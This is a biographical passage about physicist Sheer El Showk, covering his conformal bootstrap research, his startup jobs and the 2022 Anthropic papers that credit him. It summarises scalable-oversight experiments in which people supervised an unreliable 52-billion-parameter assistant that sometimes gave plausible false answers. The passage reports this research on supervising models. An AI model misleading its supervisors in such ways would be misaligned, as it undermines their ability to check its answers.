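Sometimes even the seed can be found without linear programming. El-Showk and Paulos guessed a single operator at random, corrected it, and then added derivatives and operators in stages until they had 75 operators satisfying 150 equations. Each operator brings two unknowns, a dimension and a coefficient, so a solution on the boundary can satisfy the equations with half as many operators. El-Showk and Paulos concluded that the sparseness the group had noticed in the Ising model in 2014 is typical of theories on the boundary, and thought this partly explained why the bootstrap finds real theories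 there. The argument makes it plausible that special theories end up on the boundary, but it does not prove that any particular one does.

The flow equations do not require the coefficients to be positive, so they can reach non-unitary theories, which linear programming cannot handle. El-Showk and Paulos followed a simple theory of this kind, in which the correlation functions factorise, to negative scaling dimensions. Later work applied the method to the Lee–Yang theory, which describes a magnet in an imaginary magnetic field. Erramilli cautions that without positivity it is unclear how such solutions correspond to physical theories.

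The method's weak point is that the list of operators may change along the way. An operator must be removed if its coefficient falls to zero, and another must be added if the functional touches zero somewhere new. El-Showk and Paulos found that these changes usually signal interesting solutions, such as the Ising kink, so the flow is likely to need repair at the points physicists most want to study. The method is easier to apply in one dimension, where operators have no spin, than in higher dimensions, where the spins on the list can also change. El-Showk and Paulos had tried it in two and three dimensions but left realistic applications for later.

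The review *The Conformal Bootstrap* (2018) called the idea promising and said it needed to be extended to higher dimensions, but that has been slow. Most numerical studies still use semidefinite programming, usually with a solver called SDPB, which has to start again whenever the number of derivatives increases. To avoid those restarts, Erramilli developed a systematic way to switch to a new list of operators when the old one fails. The prototype went from 7 derivatives to 22 in a test on two-dimensional theories whose operators have spin. Ten years later, the large savings of 2016 have not carried over to the problems that use the most computing time.

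*Extremal bootstrapping* appears to be El Showk's last physics paper. It came out online in May 2016 and in the *Journal of High Energy Physics* in March 2018. IPMU's publication list contains no title that is clearly later, but it doesn't date individual papers or name the less cited ones.

### Nascent AI, Lore AI and Coiled

The Org is the only source that names El Showk's employers after physics. It lists three positions before Anthropic: founder and president of Nascent AI, chief technology officer of Lore AI, and senior software engineer at Coiled from 2020. It gives no reason for the move out of physics and does not describe El Showk's work at any of the three companies.

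It is uncertain whether El Showk joined Nascent AI or Lore AI first. According to the profile, El Showk joined Nascent AI in 2019 and "then" became chief technology officer of Lore AI in 2018, so at least one date or the order must be wrong. One of Lore AI's founders is on the 2018 speaker list for a technology conference in Washington, so the company existed by then, but this does not settle when El Showk joined. The profile's heading also gives El Showk's title as "CTO", although the career described in the text ends at Anthropic. The profile's account of the physics posts agrees with the thesis and the papers wherever they overlap, so its list of employers is probably correct, but its dates for Nascent AI and Lore AI are unreliable.

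The profile does not explain what Nascent AI made. The conference page, MERL Tech's *Hedeer El-Showk* (2018), named after the co-founder who was speaking, describes Lore AI as a startup that helped people work with "big text". It used natural language processing (software that analyses human language) and automation.

Two undated business directories describe a product called Salient, which may be later than Sheer El Showk's time at the company. According to SPEEDA Edge, its customers were company lawyers and investment analysts with large numbers of documents to read. They could load PDFs, spreadsheets and emails, and the software would label important terms and clauses, identify people and organisations, and turn text into structured data. It searched by concept, so it could find relevant passages that used different words from the query, and it could learn an organisation's own vocabulary.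 Legaltech Hub's *Salient by Lore Ai* adds that the software looked for obligations and risks in contracts and used patterns in past contracts to make predictions about future ones. It places the headquarters in France, with offices there and in the United States. Both descriptions read like marketing copy, and neither includes any measurement of how well the software worked.

Coiled was a new company when El Showk joined. Its chief executive, Matthew Rocklin, is the original author of Dask, according to Coiled's *Open source maintainer*, and had led a team working on it at the chip company NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *Matthew Rocklin*. Dask is a free tool for the programming language Python that splits a computation into parts and runs them at the same time. Its commands resemble those of packages data scientists already use, such as NumPy and Pandas, but it can spread the work over all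 the cores of a laptop or over a large cluster of machines, according to Talk Python's *Dask as a Platform Service with Coiled* (2020). A bootstrap plot of the older kind, with hundreds of independent points, is easy to divide up in this way.

Setting up a Dask cluster can take serious effort, and Rocklin launched Coiled with Hugo Bowne-Anderson and others to sell a service that runs Dask computations in the cloud. Besides El Showk, the physicists at Coiled have included a Dask maintainer who, according to *About Me*, earned a doctorate in experimental astrophysics and worked on the IceCube collaboration before turning to software.

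## Anthropic from December 2021, and what is known since

El Showk left Coiled in December 2021 to join Anthropic as a member of technical staff, according to The Org. Anthropic was then in its first year and had no product on the market. Its researchers were training language models with up to about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and studying how such models behave and how to make them safe.

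About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, according to its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. The page describes the current workforce, not that of 2021.

### Credits on the papers

At least seven Anthropic papers from 2022 list El Showk as an author, some spelling his name "El-Showk". The earliest, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., February 2022), argues that average performance improves predictably as models grow, but single abilities can appear abruptly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 8% of three-digit additions right with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., April 2022) describes training one model to predict crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies,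 then using its scores to train the assistant.

The April paper is also the first to describe what El Showk did. According to the list of contributions at the end, El Showk "helped with pretraining research and dataset construction". Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. A May paper on repeated training data uses the same wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the most specific credit. It lists El Showk among the core contributors to Anthropic's training systems and adds that El Showk and Scott Johnston "worked on optimizing pretraining for ML efficiency", which presumably means getting a better model out of the same amount of computing.

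None of this shows that El Showk thought of the experiments. The seven papers have between 18 and 51 authors each because they all depended on models and computer systems that much of the company had helped build, and Anthropic credited the builders as authors. Jared Kaplan conceived and led the April project, and Yuntao Bai ran most of its reinforcement learning experiments. Kaplan and Saurav Kadavath designed and carried out most of the work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For the second Ising paper, which had six authors, a co-author's history credits El Showk with a particular idea, whereas the credits at Anthropic are for work on the models.

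### Repeated training data

The May paper, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), is the closest of the seven to El Showk's credited work because it concerns what goes into a pretraining dataset. Large text collections contain many duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat good sources such as Wikipedia on purpose. The paper examines how much harm this repetition does.

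They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the main experiment, 90% of the training text appeared only once, and the other 10% was a small sample of text, repeated. They varied the size of the sample but kept its total share at 10%, so a sample equal to 1% of the training data appeared ten times, and one equal to 0.01% appeared a thousand times. They then measured how well the model predicted new text.

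Repeating data a moderate number of times did more damage than repeating it a few times or a very large number of times, both of which did little. When a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 0.1% of the data 100 times, it predicted new text about as well as a model half its size, even though the other 90% of its training data contained no deliberate repeats.

The damage was greatest around the point where the model had memorised the repeated sample. Hernandez and colleagues suggested why, using some rough arithmetic. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is about 2.0 per token for a model with 800 million parameters, about 2.2 for one with 400 million, and zero for text that a model knows by heart. Suppose the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth of its data. Its average loss in training is then

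$$0.9\times 2.2+0.1\times 0=1.98,$$

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training pushes the average loss down, so it can favour memorisation even when this makes the model much worse on everything new. If the sample is large and appears only a few times, the model cannot memorise it. If the sample is tiny, memorising it takes up hardly any capacity. This would explain the peak in the middle, but nobody in the group measured how much capacity the memorised text actually occupied.

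Repeated data harmed copying far more than general prediction. Earlier Anthropic work had traced language models' ability to copy a passage to induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted eleven times in a row. With 3% repeated data, at the most harmful frequency, some models copied as badly as normal ones a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same amount of repetition reduced their effective size by at most 15%.

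In a very small model, the effect is visible in single words. The last three times the name "Potters" appeared, the normally trained model gave the correct ending a probability of more than 97% after "Pot", while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%. A direct measure of the induction heads also fell at low levels of repetition, though not as far as copying did, so damaged induction heads are a plausible cause of the bad copying. The group looked inside a two-layer model to see how the heads had gone wrong but found no clear answer.

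Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from these results and predicted that data repeated just twice would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They expected the real effect to be milder, because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens. They also repeated a random sample, not the high-quality text that developers would choose to repeat, and did not try the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

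*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) covers the related case of a developer who has too little text and trains on all of it several times. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats and is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets, although the model still learns something from the repeated text. This can be reconciled with the 2022 finding that a great many repeats do little harm, because the sample in the 2022 experiment shrank as the number of repeats rose, while the amount of distinct text in the later one stayed the same.

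### Softmax linear units

In 2022, induction heads were among the few parts of a language model that researchers could explain. The neurons in the layers between the attention heads were much harder to explain. A neuron is a unit that produces a number, its activation, in response to the text, and many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features (such as "this is German" or "this number counts people") than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons.

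Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the network's design. They replaced its activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. The standard formula treats every neuron separately. The new one, called SoLU, makes neurons compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and softmax converts it into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs. In a layer of four neurons, if a feature is concentrated in one neuron, with inputs $(4,0,0,0)$, the output is still roughly $(4,0,0,0)$. If the feature is spread evenly, as $(1,1,1,1)$, each output is only $1/4$. This favors giving a feature its own neuron.

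On its own, the change made models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a step called LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. The new models then performed almost exactly like ordinary ones at every size the researchers tried, up to 50 billion parameters.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to understand, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron. They had a minute or two to decide whether one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the neuron's strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

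In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that seemed to make sense rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in those with SoLU. In the largest models, with 64 layers, it was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, a gap that could easily be chance with only 60 neurons in each group. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU does not account for the whole improvement.

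The neurons were often quite specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people. Three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with the earliest layers of ordinary models, but in the SoLU models they could explain many neurons there.

SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can scale it back up. The network can then keep using superposition in small activations that a researcher would probably overlook. One member of the group checked this on a neuron for "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples, and found many more unrelated ones after LayerNorm, mostly where the neuron was only weakly active. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. Still, if the result is right, SoLU makes some features easier to find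 and others harder.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had looked only at the strongest activations, but a neuron can respond to one thing when highly active and to many things when less active. Their later work, *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined the whole range of activations.

The SoLU paper lists El Showk as one of five core contributors to the training infrastructure. It attributes the ideas to conversations among Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Tristan Hume.

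### Supervising an unreliable model

Training an assistant on people's choices works only if people can tell which reply is better. The model's own estimate of whether it is right could help them. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could make such estimates fairly well, particularly on multiple-choice questions, but were less reliable on kinds of tasks they had not been trained to judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) shows that the problem remains, with a case in which a model answered a question about coal correctly but, when asked whether it knew the answer, said it did not.

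Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied what people can do with a model they cannot trust. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot judge well unaided. It is hard to study because researchers need a way to judge the answers to tell whether the supervision worked. The paper used "sandwiching", an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare the results with the experts' answers.

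The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. They could chat with an assistant of 52 billion parameters as they liked, and restart the conversation whenever they suspected that it had talked itself into a mistake. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The percentages of correct answers were:

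| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

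People using the model scored about ten points higher than either people or the model alone. Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, some asked separately whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation in between to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked it up in the text.

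Only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each who scored so well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the model could add little. The exclusions are fair, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. But they also removed the people the model was least likely to help, so the average benefit looks larger than it would have been for all ten.

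Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone supervising a system that nobody can check would not have this feedback. Even so, participants were often too confident. Their combined vote assigned 99% confidence to 84 of the MMLU answers, but only 81% of those were right. Sometimes the assistant said something false but plausible, and the participants did not know enough to object. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. They had chosen it as a simple starting point, mainly to show that sandwiching experiments were possible.

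Later assessments largely agree. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the study a first proof of concept and lists later methods that researchers have assessed in the same way, including training a stronger model on a weaker one's imperfect labels. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that how to verify that any such method achieves what its designers intended is still an open problem. Sandwiching cannot settle this for models that outperform every expert, because nobody can mark their answers.

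Bowman led the project and did most of the experimental work. The contribution statement includes El Showk only among "all other listed authors", who had worked on the models or infrastructure behind the experiment.

The last of the seven papers, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), replaced human judgements of which replies were harmful with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles.

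### After 2022

The Org's profile of El Showk lists no later job and no change of title at Anthropic. The profile is undated, so it does not show whether El Showk still works there.

El Showk does not seem to have individually spoken or written in public about the risks of AI. The Anthropic papers discuss these risks, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* ends with recommendations for policymakers. Its contribution statement lists Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli and Dario Amodei as the writers and does not mention El Showk.
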